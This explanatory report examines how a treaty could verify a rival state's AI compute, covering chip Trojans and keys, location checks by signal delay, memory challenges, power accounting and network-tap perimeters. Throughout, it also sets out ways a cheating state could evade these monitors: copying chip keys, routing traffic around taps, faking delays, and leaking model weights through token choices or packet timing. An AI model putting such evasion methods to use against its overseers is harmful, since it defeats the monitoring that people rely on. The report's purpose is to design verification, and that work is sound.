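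If 1,000 devices contained a Trojan, this sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them, but if only ten did, the chance would be 1 per cent. Aarne and Petrie would also distribute the devices at random, so that a cheat couldn't arrange to receive the corrupted ones. If A had corrupted 1,000 of a million devices and received 100,000 of the million, it could expect to get only about 100 of the corrupted ones.

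As with tampering in a data centre, sampling works much better against a large training run than against the theft of secrets. Harack and colleagues warn that a single altered device could let an attacker into a protected group of AI chips that holds large amounts of sensitive data.

Harack and colleagues also point out that microscopes can reliably image older chips with a single layer and much larger transistors. Such chips are too slow to train leading models, but B may not need to trust the AI chips themselves. If older chips can handle the monitoring, B can concentrate its inspections on them.

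### Who else knows the key?

A chip built exactly to a trustworthy design can still be insecure for B if its manufacturer kept a copy of the key. Manufacturers may load keys into finished chips, a step Rekhi and colleagues call provisioning. By then it is too late to insert a Trojan circuit, but a dishonest employee can still copy the keys.

The chip could make its own key instead. If it uses a random number generator, it has to store the result, perhaps in tiny fuses that an attacker could read with a microscope. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* favours a physical unclonable function inside the chip. This works like the enclosures that generate their own keys, but it derives the key from tiny differences between transistors. The manufacturer can't predict or choose these differences, so it doesn't automatically know the key.

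This protects well against a manufacturer that might try to read the key but will build the chip as designed. Sanctum, a research design that uses this technique, assumes such a manufacturer. But a malicious manufacturer could add a circuit that copies the key as soon as the chip has calculated it. B can't rule that out, so it would still have to inspect samples under a microscope.

B would also need a way to revoke the key that the designer uses to approve firmware updates. B can't rely on the designer's reference copy of the firmware either, so Baker and colleagues suggest that A and B create one together by simulating a correct startup in a protected computing environment. They acknowledge that such an environment is secure only on hardware that B has other reasons to trust, so B would still need to find trustworthy hardware.

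### What can a proof guarantee?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification. For example, a small circuit might check whether two 64-bit numbers are equal. It has 2^128 possible input pairs, far more than anyone could test, but a proof can cover them all. If the designer had hidden a trigger that made the circuit report two different numbers as equal, the proof would fail.

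A proof has limits that matter for a treaty. It can't show that the specification is the right one, and it may not cover secrets that leak through power use. It also applies only to the design, so if someone changed the dopants during manufacture, the proof would still be correct but would no longer describe the circuit in A's server.

Size is the main obstacle. The Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, and Baker and colleagues report that people found more than 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years. Some hypervisors, which keep the programs on a shared machine apart, have only tens of thousands of lines. An operating system for treaty monitoring could also omit most drivers and all graphics. One precedent is seL4, a small operating system published in 2009 with a proof that its code was correct.

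Formal verification takes a lot of skilled work. Baker and colleagues expected in 2025 that AI could reduce the cost and extend the method to more complex designs, but they didn't measure the saving. B wouldn't have to trust the AI, because a simple program can check a finished proof whoever wrote it. B could even accept a proof written by A's models.

### Thirty years of nuclear measuring equipment

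Nuclear arms control has a smaller version of the same problem. An inspector can confirm that an object is a genuine warhead by measuring its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal secrets about its design. Since the early 1990s, researchers have worked on information barriers, devices that analyse the measurement internally and show only "pass" or "fail". The warhead's owner must be sure that the device leaks nothing (certification), and the inspector must be sure that its result is accurate (authentication).

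Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, reviewed almost 30 years of this work and found that no device had satisfied both sides, which they blamed on a lack of trust in the electronics. Their own prototype used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, has about 4,200 transistors, and hobbyists and researchers have reconstructed the entire circuit from photographs. The processor's makers are very unlikely to have planned a backdoor for this inspection device, because it was designed 40 years later. The prototype detected subtle differences in radiation within two to three minutes.

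*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that uses no digital processing. The team built it from about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and single transistors, that inspectors can X-ray or take apart. The sensitive signal passes through only 15 of them, and a row of lights displays a simple count. In tests, the device distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium. Kowitt and colleagues warn that someone could still replace a component during manufacture or shipping, and they have not worked out how to authenticate the detector, cables or power supply.

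The other side can also tamper with an inspector's device while holding it. Under New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, the host country could partly take apart the inspectors' equipment and stored it between inspections. The inspectors mainly checked that their detectors still responded to radiation. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proposed a better check in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*. The inspector runs the device with a secret series of random settings before handing it over, then repeats the series when it comes back and compares the results. In a demonstration, this exposed two software attacks. One was designed to add false radiation readings only at the scheduled time of the inspection, so that a warhead missing a tenth of its nuclear material would seem complete.

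B could test a data-centre monitor in the same way after A had examined it. However, the method only detects changes, so it wouldn't find a backdoor that was already there during the first test.

The nuclear record is strong evidence that rivals find it hard to trust the same electronics, because a radiation test is much simpler than monitoring AI. It is weaker evidence that they never could, because New START never required the two governments to agree on an information barrier. The treaty allowed only simple neutron counts, mostly to confirm that an object was not nuclear.

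Old processors are far too slow for most AI monitoring. The 6502 in the Apple IIe runs at a million cycles a second and handles one byte at a time. Even if it could read a byte in every cycle, B would need 1,250 of them just to read the data from one 10-gigabit-per-second connection. A 6502 can easily compare two short numbers, though, and some verification designs need little more than that from the device B has to trust.

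### One shared design or two separate ones?

Aarne and Petrie think that states could eventually agree on a standard flexHEG design, and they describe several ways to reach one:

- **Examine an existing design together.** This looks like the quickest option, but companies design commercial security features for weaker attackers and often rush them to market. Open-source projects such as OpenTitan may be a better starting point.
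- **Create a new design together.** Each side would have to justify every choice, which would make it harder to hide a subtle weakness. Some people have suspected the US National Security Agency of planting such weaknesses in two American encryption standards.
- **Use one processor from each side.** Both processors would follow the same specification, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. The extra processor might raise the cost of security from 5 to 10 per cent of the AI chip's price.

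Two rival states, A and B, would choose different methods for different parts. Experts can examine software and chip logic that someone else designed, but enclosures are harder to check, so the two states might need to design those together. Alternatively, B could make the enclosures for A's chips, since B has a strong incentive to make them hard for A to open. B shouldn't make the only guarantee processor, because B could hide a flaw in it that would let B restrict A's chips.

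Cankaya urges researchers to give much lower priority to processors that two rival states would both trust. The reasons include the nuclear record and dopant Trojans. Securing the supply chain for a complex processor also takes years, even when only one country has to trust the result. In Cankaya's alternative, the only parts both sides need to trust are simple optical ones, such as splitters that copy a light signal and links that carry data in one direction. These contain no logic, so either side can check one in a laboratory. All the computing takes place on machines that at most one side trusts.

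Like Cankaya's proposal, a flexHEG device with two processors allows each side to distrust the other's chip. But both sides must trust the enclosure around the mechanism that compares the outputs, so Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting two enclosures, one from each side. Cankaya relies on cameras, sensors or guards to protect the equipment. Cankaya's approach looks more realistic for a treaty that had to start soon, because the states wouldn't have to wait for a new chip that both had approved.

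### Two devices, one answer

Suppose A's records state that a declared model gave a particular answer to a particular question on 3 March. B has a cryptographic fingerprint of this record and chooses it for a check, which takes place in a guarded room at A's data centre:

1. A supplies the model, the question and the recorded answer, and B's equipment confirms that they match the fingerprint.
2. A small device that B trusts keeps the recorded answer and sends only the model and the question to a fast AI server.
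3. The server, which B doesn't trust, runs the model and returns its own answer.
4. B's device compares the two answers and reports "match" or "no match".
5. A repeats the calculation on its own equipment and compares the result with a copy of the report from B's device.

If the server had a Trojan and received the recorded answer, it could return that answer without running the model. Because it doesn't receive the answer, it would have to guess the whole text. B can therefore use powerful commercial chips for the heavy computation, and the device B has to trust can be simple enough to verify formally.

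This protection disappears when the answer is easy to guess. If the server only has to report whether a model passed a safety test, a compromised server can always return "pass". B could expose the compromised server by occasionally including a model that B knows will fail.

A might also hide the recorded answer inside the question, since it supplies both. If one of A's companies made the server, a Trojan in it could extract the answer. B should avoid suppliers that might work for A, or repeat the calculation on servers from different suppliers. Baker and colleagues recommend using several suppliers for hardware that B owns, though this won't reveal backdoors the suppliers have coordinated.

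### Shared flaws, disputes and leaks

State A's equipment doesn't protect state B against A, because A controls what the equipment reports. For extra protection, B needs several devices of its own. A flaw shared by these devices could defeat them all, so Cankaya wants them to have separately sourced components and little common code. This is difficult for advanced chips, since TSMC may make the chips for two competing brands.

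The two sides' machines may also produce different results when nobody has cheated, because they may do the same additions in a different order. Cankaya would have A record the details that determine this order. Most of them stay fixed while a model is running, and the main exception is the number of requests the chips process together, which A can record as a single number. Different types of hardware should then be able to produce identical results.

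If B's device reports "no match" and A's reports "match", neither side has a reason to accept the other's result, so A could dispute every damaging finding. The two sides could settle the dispute by comparing their intermediate results at the halfway point, then halfway through whichever part contains the first difference, and so on. In a calculation with a million steps, about 20 comparisons would find the first step where the results differ, and a simple device could then check only that step. A disagreement would be more disruptive in a flexHEG device that locks whenever its two processors disagree, because B could disable A's server by making B's processor give a wrong answer.

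B could also use its device to smuggle out A's secrets. Even if the device sends only the words "match" and "no match", it could hide information in the timing or brightness of the light that carries them. In Cankaya's design, A's equipment receives each report and sends it on as a new signal, at a time A controls. B gets a copy of the new signal to confirm that A hasn't changed the report.

The reports can still leak a little information. B's device could send one bit by falsely reporting a failure, and if it could choose which of 1,024 checks to fail, the choice would carry ten bits. A would notice, because its own equipment would have found a match, but A couldn't be sure that the error was deliberate. Cankaya proposes agreeing in advance on how many such faults are acceptable. At ten bits each, 100 faults a year would leak 1,000 bits, which is a negligible part of a model's weights but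 enough for three 256-bit encryption keys, so A would have to keep its keys out of the room.

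## How can false identities, locations and measurements be detected?

Electronics that State B trusts completely can still give it a false picture of State A's data centre. A power meter can be accurate while a second cable carries electricity past it, and a genuine chip can sign true statements from a building that isn't on B's list. B therefore has to test four claims that A makes about its equipment:

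| A's claim | B's check | What the check assumes | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is the chip you registered | The chip signs a new random number | Nobody has copied the chip's private key | Inspectors examine the chip itself, or its physical quirks match earlier measurements |
| It is at the declared site | B's servers time the chip's replies | The key is still uncopied, and the servers report honest times | Inspectors count the chips on site |
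| Its memory holds what I say | A monitor asks for random pieces of the contents and times the replies | A can't fetch or recreate the data fast enough | Inspectors disconnect the server from other machines during the test |
| These readings describe its work | The readings must add up to the declared work | The sensors cover all the equipment, and B can convert their readings into operations | Heat output, cooling equipment and hidden wiring |

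When one of these assumptions is wrong, the check can still pass. B needs the independent evidence for that reason.

### Is this the registered chip?

A serial number on a label is weak evidence that a server is genuine. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the alleged scheme, in which non-working replicas with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers stood in for servers that had already gone to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. The paper recommends that inspectors confirm that equipment works and use serial numbers only for a first screening.

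A signed challenge is stronger. B records each chip's public key at the factory. B later sends the chip a new random number to sign, so A can't replay an old reply.

However, the signature shows only that the device answering B has the private key. It identifies the chip only if nobody, including the chip's owner, can copy that key. But researchers have extracted such keys from commercial server processors.

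*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying a chip by its physical quirks instead of a stored key, much as a physical unclonable function does. A program makes the chip's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it depends on tiny manufacturing differences. Before the chip is sold, B would record its results for many random starting numbers, then use a different one for each check.

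In a test on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, one run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. Taking the better match from two runs gave no errors. But the test was too small to rule out a two-run error rate of 1.5 per cent, or 450 wrong identifications among 30,000 chips. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that the fingerprints survive transport, temperature changes and years of use, or that A couldn't simulate a chip well enough to answer in its place. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes a related check based on the pattern of delays in a chip's memory.

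B could also ask to see the chip. Under a proposal that Avellar and Grunewald describe for export controls, the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send a randomly chosen chip to an embassy or similar office. Data centres already replace faulty chips, about 0.45 per cent a year in one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, so an occasional request would add little work. B's experts could look for a changed label or a replica. But a chip can cross a large country in a day, so its arrival wouldn't show which building it came from.

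### How far away can the chip be?

GPS is a poor way to locate a chip under a treaty. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, notes that researchers built a working GPS spoofer for about $200. Satellite signals also may not reach chips inside a data centre. The report recommends measuring how long a chip takes to answer a signed challenge from a landmark, a server at a known location.

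The signal has to travel to the chip and back, so

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × signal speed.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 5 × 200 = 1,000 km from the landmark. Light travels through air at about 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit to 1,500 km. B should use the higher figure if A might have a radio or laser link.

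The signal speed assumed when converting a delay into a distance can change the result. In an example from IAPS, a signal takes 4.665 milliseconds to travel one way between a chip in Tokyo and a landmark in Osaka. At fibre speed, the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, so it is very unlikely to be in China. A signal from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 km and can't rule China out. But at the speed of light in air, the limit for the Tokyo chip rises to about 1,400 km, which can't rule out Shanghai, about 1,360 km from Osaka. IAPS expects that using the higher speed would often leave honest owners unable to prove where their chips are, perhaps in more than half of cases.

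### Why can't a cheat shorten the distance?

A can delay a reply, but it can't make a signal travel faster than light. Adding 10 milliseconds to a 10-millisecond round trip raises the chip's maximum possible distance from the landmark, calculated at fibre speed, from 1,000 to 2,000 km. The chip is still within the larger circle, so B's estimate is less precise but still correct. If A puts another device near the landmark to forward the challenge to the real chip, the signal still has to reach the chip and return. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that when a reply is too slow to rule out a forbidden location, the regulator should treat the chip as if it were there.

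B can draw a circle around each of several landmarks, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Delays make the overlap larger, but the chip will still be inside it.

Systems that estimate a chip's most likely position from ordinary internet delays don't have this protection. IAPS cites research in which added delays moved a device's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection. Ordinary delays are also a poor guide to distance. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai was about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart. A signal in fibre could travel 35,600 km each way in 356 milliseconds, so a delay that long doesn't rule out any location on Earth.

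A copied key defeats even the strict limit, because the device that answers is close to the landmark but isn't the registered chip. A hardware fingerprint could prevent this if A couldn't reproduce it, but Tee and Happel's test takes about 2.9 seconds. A variation of just 1 per cent in that time would add 29 milliseconds of uncertainty, or 2,900 km at fibre speed.

B also has to protect the landmarks, because an attacker who controls them can report false times. In one study that IAPS cites, an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift the estimated position by about 700 km. O'Gara and colleagues recommend using many well-protected landmarks and repeating the measurements. They also suggest comparing the results with internet providers' records of the route the data took.

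### Is a country-sized circle good enough?

For export controls, a regulator may need to know only that a chip isn't in a forbidden country. A treaty verifier needs much more precision, since A's declared data centre and its secret one may be in the same province. Locating a chip to within 1,000 km only narrows the search to about 3.1 million square kilometres. To place a chip within 10 km at fibre speed, B would need a reply within 0.1 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign it. The landmark would therefore have to be in or near A's data centre, where A could most easily tamper with it.

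Delay checks also don't work while a chip is in a crate or a warehouse. The chip has no power or network connection there, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, so it could disappear before its first check.

The technology is advancing mainly because of chip smuggling. Engineers have tested a rudimentary version on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia has also developed optional software that estimates a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the software is about as accurate as other internet-based location services. Nvidia now offers a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence, which uses signed evidence from its chips to check their integrity. Such software is useful to a company that wants to track its own chips, but A could decline to use it because it is optional.

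Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a basic system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate up to $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Even the highest of these figures is small compared with the $900 million that 30,000 chips would cost.

In the United States, the proposed Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported AI chips. A House committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, and in November it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defence bill. The semiconductor industry's trade association called such tracking "potentially infeasible". However, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative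 Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him they could do it. Foster said they never put this in writing.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that delay checks combined with physical inspections are the most feasible way to verify location. It predicts that they will produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that their serious shortcomings have received too little attention. Catching some smugglers would make an export-control system worthwhile, but catching some violations would not be enough for B, because A has the skills to look for a copyable key and may be hiding thousands of chips.

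### What is in the chip's memory?

To confirm that a server holds the model that A declared, or that A has erased an earlier one, B can use a memory challenge. B's monitor picks random pieces of the data that should be in the server's memory. It requests a cryptographic fingerprint of each piece, combined with a new random number, and measures how quickly the answer arrives.

B can test whether the memory contains anything else by filling it with random data, which A can't compress to make room, and then requesting randomly chosen pieces. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has 640 gigabytes of chip memory. If A secretly keeps 64 gigabytes for another purpose, a tenth of B's data won't fit, so each piece B requests has a 10 per cent chance of being missing. After 29 requests, B has about a 95 per cent chance of having requested at least one missing piece.

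A might keep the missing data on another machine and fetch it when B asks, so B has to measure how quickly A responds. Reading a server's own main memory takes roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Fetching data from another server over a fast data-centre connection takes about 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds, and reading it from a very fast solid-state drive takes a few thousand.

A monitor attached directly to the server can detect these differences, but one on the other side of the country can't. If a challenge takes 10 milliseconds to travel over the internet and back, normal variation in traffic would hide an extra 2,000 nanoseconds, which is only one part in 5,000. Fast links within a data centre can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. When B can't distinguish the response times of several machines, it can conclude only that the data is somewhere among them. Inspectors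 could then disconnect the group from other machines and test it together.

Filling the fast memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their drives would take hours. The servers couldn't do their normal work during the test, so B couldn't repeat it constantly. The result would also apply only to the machines B tested, at the time of the test, so A could erase a forbidden model from every declared server and still have a copy on a disk elsewhere.

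### Do the readings add up to the declared work?

Memory challenges reveal little about how hard the chips worked last month. For that, B can use compute accounting, which compares the total amount of computing with the amount that A's declared jobs explain. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this with external sensors:

- **Chip time.** B measures how long the chips were active and calculates how long the declared jobs should have taken.
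- **Operations.** B estimates the number of operations from power use and other readings, then compares it with the number the declared jobs needed.
- **Physical signatures.** B checks whether the pattern of power use or data traffic over time matches the declared jobs.

An accurate meter isn't enough, because B has to convert the readings into work. For the first method, the conversion is

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation).

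Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves on useful work. According to Baker and colleagues, it can range from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the task, the hardware and the software. An error in the utilisation figure can be far larger than an error in the meter.

Suppose A's 30,000 chips each have a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and a utilisation of 40 per cent. This gives the 4 × 10^14 operations per second in the earlier examples, or about 3.8 × 10^26 operations a year from all the chips. A declares 2.65 × 10^26 and secretly uses the remaining 1.1 × 10^26 for a run over the treaty limit. B's meters correctly show that every chip was active all year. Whether B notices the missing work depends on the utilisation it assumes:

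| Utilisation B assumes | Unexplained chip time if A hides the run | Unexplained chip time if A declares everything |
|---|---|---|
| 28 per cent | None | None |
| 40 per cent | 30 per cent | None |
| 50 per cent | 44 per cent | 20 per cent |

If B assumes 28 per cent, the declared jobs seem to explain all the chip time, and B misses the entire forbidden run. If B assumes 50 per cent, it notices A's cheating but would also suspect an honest A of hiding about 9.5 × 10^25 operations, almost enough for a forbidden run.

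Baker and colleagues recommend that B assume high utilisation, so that A can't gain hidden capacity by being more efficient than B expected. To avoid accusing honest states, B should base its estimate on the best utilisation that similar clusters achieve in practice, and could help A reach it.

It is also difficult to estimate how many operations a chip has performed from the electricity it used, because the energy per operation depends on the type of arithmetic, how much data the chip moves and how hot it is. When Meta trained Llama 3, the training speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. Training software also often repeats calculations because this can be faster than storing the results. A party could pass off hidden work as repetition, so Baker and colleagues suggest that the treaty could limit how much repetition is allowed.

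B can use the three methods to check one another. If A has found a faster way to run a declared job, the job's power pattern may also change. But A may be able to produce the expected pattern in less chip time and use the remaining time for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues want researchers to find out whether A could do this.

All three methods would fail if A could fill gaps in its account with jobs that never took place. Re-running random samples of declared training is a further check that the declared jobs are real.

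### A genuine sensor in false surroundings

A digital signature can show which meter produced a reading, but not whether the meter covers all the equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and comparing the readings with the cooling equipment and heat emissions. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat. If the building gives off 25 megawatts of heat but the meters show only 21 megawatts of electricity, the unexplained 4 megawatts would be enough to run about 5,700 undeclared chips at 700 watts each.

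A meter on the building's main supply would measure the power drawn by any hidden circuit on that supply, but also by cooling and other equipment. If cooling and other equipment use 15 megawatts and B knows that figure only to within 10 per cent, the uncertainty of 1.5 megawatts could hide the power used by more than 2,000 chips. Measuring each chip avoids this problem but requires thousands of meters, and engineers might have to modify the servers to fit them.

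Video from a genuine camera can also mislead. A signing key in the camera can show that it recorded the video, but the servers filmed may be replicas like those in the alleged smuggling case. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing each camera in view of another, so the second records any interference with the first. During a live inspection, an auditor can ask staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code, which makes a prepared or AI-generated video harder to use. Nuclear inspectors have a system that combines cameras with laser scanners, so a cheat would have to defeat both at once.

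### Which guarantees are indispensable?

If B relies on the chips to report their own location, they must use a key that the owner can't copy, a requirement stated by O'Gara and colleagues. Ansari considers software-based location checks possible in the near term, but thinks versions with strong tamper resistance still need research. States could therefore install location checks before they have the protection needed to make the results reliable against a government.

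B doesn't need remote location checks if its inspectors can enter the data centre. MIRI expects that inspectors could start counting chips and looking for tampering almost immediately with current technology. Baker and colleagues also rely on inspections for their custody checks, and treat cameras and identifiers that are hard to fake as possible additions. They don't include memory challenges among their main methods.

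Baker and colleagues say external sensors need protection against tampering, secure computers to analyse the readings, and a separate way to confirm that the declared jobs are real. The AI chips don't have to keep a key secret from A, but someone B trusts has to check the wiring around the sensors.

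## Can guards, cameras and external monitors replace secure chips?

If State B can check the wiring and guard the room, it may not have to trust State A's AI chips at all. In Cankaya's low-trust design, B assumes that anything the chips report could be false, and concentrates on the few cables that carry data in and out. B relies mainly on its own simple devices, but someone has to watch the building for as long as the treaty lasts.

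### One question and its answer

Suppose a customer sends a question to a model in A's data centre on 3 March. In Cankaya's design, the question and its answer leave a trail:

1. A's gateway decrypts the question and sends it along an optical fibre to a group of AI servers. The group has no other data connection to the outside.
2. A passive splitter copies the signal on the fibre. In the simplest kind, two strands of glass touch, so some of the light crosses from one to the other. There are no electronics inside, and an inspector can check the splitter under a microscope.
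3. B's network tap receives the copy and calculates a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of each group of data packets. It does the same when the answer comes out. The tap handles everything as one stream of data and doesn't pick out questions or answers.
4. The fingerprints travel to B along a separate fibre. Another splitter gives A a copy, and A recalculates each fingerprint to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else. The tap adds no time stamp, because its last digits could carry a hidden message. Instead, A and B each record when the fingerprint arrives.
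5. A stores the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of what each stretch of traffic contained.

Months later, B may select that stretch for a random check. B sends the fingerprint into a guarded room in A's data centre over a one-way link. A must then supply the stored traffic and the details needed to repeat the calculation. At least three sets of computers examine them, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party. Each set checks the traffic against the fingerprint, reconstructs the question and answer, re-runs the model and checks whether the treaty allows that use. If no set finds a problem, the only information to leave the room might be the fingerprint that B sent in.

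A fails the check outright if it can't produce traffic that matches the fingerprint. If the re-run gives a different answer, or the three sets of computers disagree, the two states have to investigate, because the cause could be a technical fault.

B can return to old fingerprints with better software for as long as A has to keep the traffic, so A would have to fool tests that nobody has written yet. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which Cankaya co-wrote, assumes that a chip produces up to 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, each in about 200 bytes of packaging. On those figures, 30,000 chips would add about one petabyte (a million gigabytes) a day to the archive. The paper predicts that storage would still be a negligible part of a data centre's costs.

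### What the fingerprint proves

A hash function turns any amount of data into a short number, often 256 bits long. Changing one letter of the data gives a completely different number. To replace an incriminating record afterwards, A would have to find innocent data that gives the same number, which takes about 2^256 attempts. Preparing two matching versions in advance is easier, but it still takes about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make. Both figures hold only if A's AI models haven't found a mathematical shortcut.

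B can't work backwards from a fingerprint to the data. It can't tell whether the traffic was a conversation, a software update or part of a model, so it needs A's manifest to choose its checks sensibly. B doesn't have to trust the manifest, because the computers in the guarded room compare it with the traffic. If a record is short and predictable, B could guess its contents, fingerprint the guesses and look for a match. Fingerprinting many packets together makes this much harder.

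A matching fingerprint proves only that certain data crossed a certain cable. It doesn't reveal data that took another route or work that never left the servers.

### What needs guarding?

Cankaya divides the equipment and its surroundings into three groups:

| Treatment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Watch continuously | Everyone who enters or leaves, and the devices they touch; the cables of B's taps and sensors; radio and sound from the servers; the outer perimeter |
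| Inspect at random | Splitters, one-way links and other optical parts; the sensors that listen for hidden signals; who made each tap and computer; any seals |
| Never trust, even after inspection | Chips that the state relying on them did not make and assemble at home; software that is neither home-made nor simple enough to verify formally |

The guards need to know where every cable goes, but they don't need to examine the inside of a chip. B would install the radio and sound sensors, which could send B only an alarm so that B can't use them to spy.

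The rule about domestically made chips would suit the United States and China better than most other countries, because a state without chip factories would have to rely on an ally's.

Baker and colleagues treat cameras as a supplement, because cameras alone can't complete any of B's four tasks. Tamper-evident cameras, like those nuclear inspectors use, could show whether anyone has interfered with the chips or monitors. Baker and colleagues also suggest inspecting data centres during construction to look for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites.

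### How do the other proposals compare?

Baker and colleagues describe two off-chip layers. In the first, taps record a random sample of the data passing between servers, or even between individual chips, and B's computers check whether the sample fits the declared work. In the second, B re-runs parts of the declared work and uses power meters or similar sensors to look for undeclared work.

Both layers may need a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that B supplies and guards inside a room that A controls. The cluster resembles Cankaya's guarded room, but it could be outside A's data centre and serve several sites. Cankaya puts a room in each data centre so that A's secrets never leave the building, even in encrypted form. But each room adds a place where secrets could leak to B.

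The Oxford group led by Harack and Trager proposes a data centre that both sides have checked, with a "digital perimeter" that also commits the prover to a record of its traffic. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a similar boundary, within which either A could repeat the work in an enclosure that B controls or B could repeat it in one that A controls.

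The third option in that paper is a zero-knowledge proof, which would let A prove that a calculation was correct without showing B the data. This would remove the need for a guarded room, but such proofs are slow. Cankaya cites a system that needed about 13 minutes on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. That might be fast enough, because B checks only a sample. However, nobody has yet shown how to reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips inside such a proof.

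Scher and Thiergart of MIRI also consider simpler measures, such as having inspectors count chips and confirm that some stay switched off. They estimate that a check on how the chips in a server communicate could be ready in less than a year, but it may not distinguish training from ordinary use. They give a low rating to judging a job by how many chips it uses, since a state could split a large job into innocent-looking pieces.

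| Approach | Time to install | Cost | Intrusion | Hardware B must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Years | $120 billion to replace four million H100s | Occasional inspections for tampering | A's AI chips, their keys and their designer |
| Cankaya's perimeter | Goal of weeks or months | Goal of less than 10 per cent of the monitored hardware's cost, ideally less than 1 | Constant guarding; samples of A's secrets enter a guarded room | B's own devices, and optical parts that both states inspect |
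| Baker and colleagues' taps and sensors | Longer if every chip needs a device | Possibly millions of devices; fewer with one per rack | Inspections; B's computers analyse A's data under joint guard | Jointly vetted taps and sensors, and B's computers |
| Inspectors with present technology | Almost immediate for counting chips | Staff, plus lost computing if chips stay off | People next to the chips | Very little |

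For 30,000 chips worth $900 million, Cankaya's targets for a future design are a cost below $90 million, and ideally below $9 million. They are not estimates of what the design would cost.

Most proposals combine several approaches. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors, five include tamper-proof cameras, and four include off-chip checks. Those four also include on-chip checks, inspectors and cameras.

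### Does this avoid the tamper problem?

The low-trust design solves part of the problem because B doesn't rely on reports from A's AI chips. A can extract every key from the chips and rewrite their software without defeating B's checks.

But A can attack the tap instead. The tap signs its fingerprints, so if A copied the signing key, it could send B fingerprints of invented traffic. The easiest attack might be to send the secret traffic around the tap, through a second cable under the floor. The tap would still fingerprint the legal traffic correctly.

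B still gains something, because a tap is much easier to protect than an AI chip. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya recommends leaving complicated analysis to a separate cluster so that the tap's circuits are simple enough to inspect. There would also be fewer devices to protect. For running models, a monitored group could be as small as a few hundred chips. With 300 chips per group, the 30,000 chips would need 100 monitored boundaries, compared with 3,750 sealed servers. If A disabled a tap, B would notice that the fingerprints had stopped.

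The guards would still have to check all 3,750 servers for extra cables, hidden transmitters and removable disks. The design therefore depends on trusting the people and cameras around A's chips rather than the chips themselves.

External monitors also can't stop a violation. If A expels the guards, its chips will keep working, whereas a compliance-locked chip would stop when its licence ran out. *How to Catch a GPU* treats a shutdown as a reliable last resort, because the operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. But the operator of A's data centre answers to A, so B can't count on a shutdown once A stops cooperating.

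### How could a secret result get out?

Suppose A trains a forbidden model inside the perimeter. The fingerprinting design doesn't try to stop A from hiding the instructions in ordinary-looking questions. But A would then need to get the result out without leaving suspicious traffic for B to check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* examines several ways A might do this.

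**Packet headers and timing.** A could hide a message in each packet's technical details, such as connection numbers, or in the gaps between packets. The proposed defence is an active warden, a device that overwrites these details and sends the packets out on a fixed schedule. Some of the new values must be random, but neither state should choose them, so A and B each commit to a secret number, reveal it, and combine the two.

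**The wording of answers.** A language model often has several almost equally good choices for the next word, and small rounding differences can determine which one it picks. If B's re-run tolerates such differences, A can encode data in these choices. The paper estimates that A could leak about 0.1 bits per token this way. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, 30,000 chips could leak 6 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in about 15 days. Exact re-runs are essential to the design because they could prevent most of this leakage.

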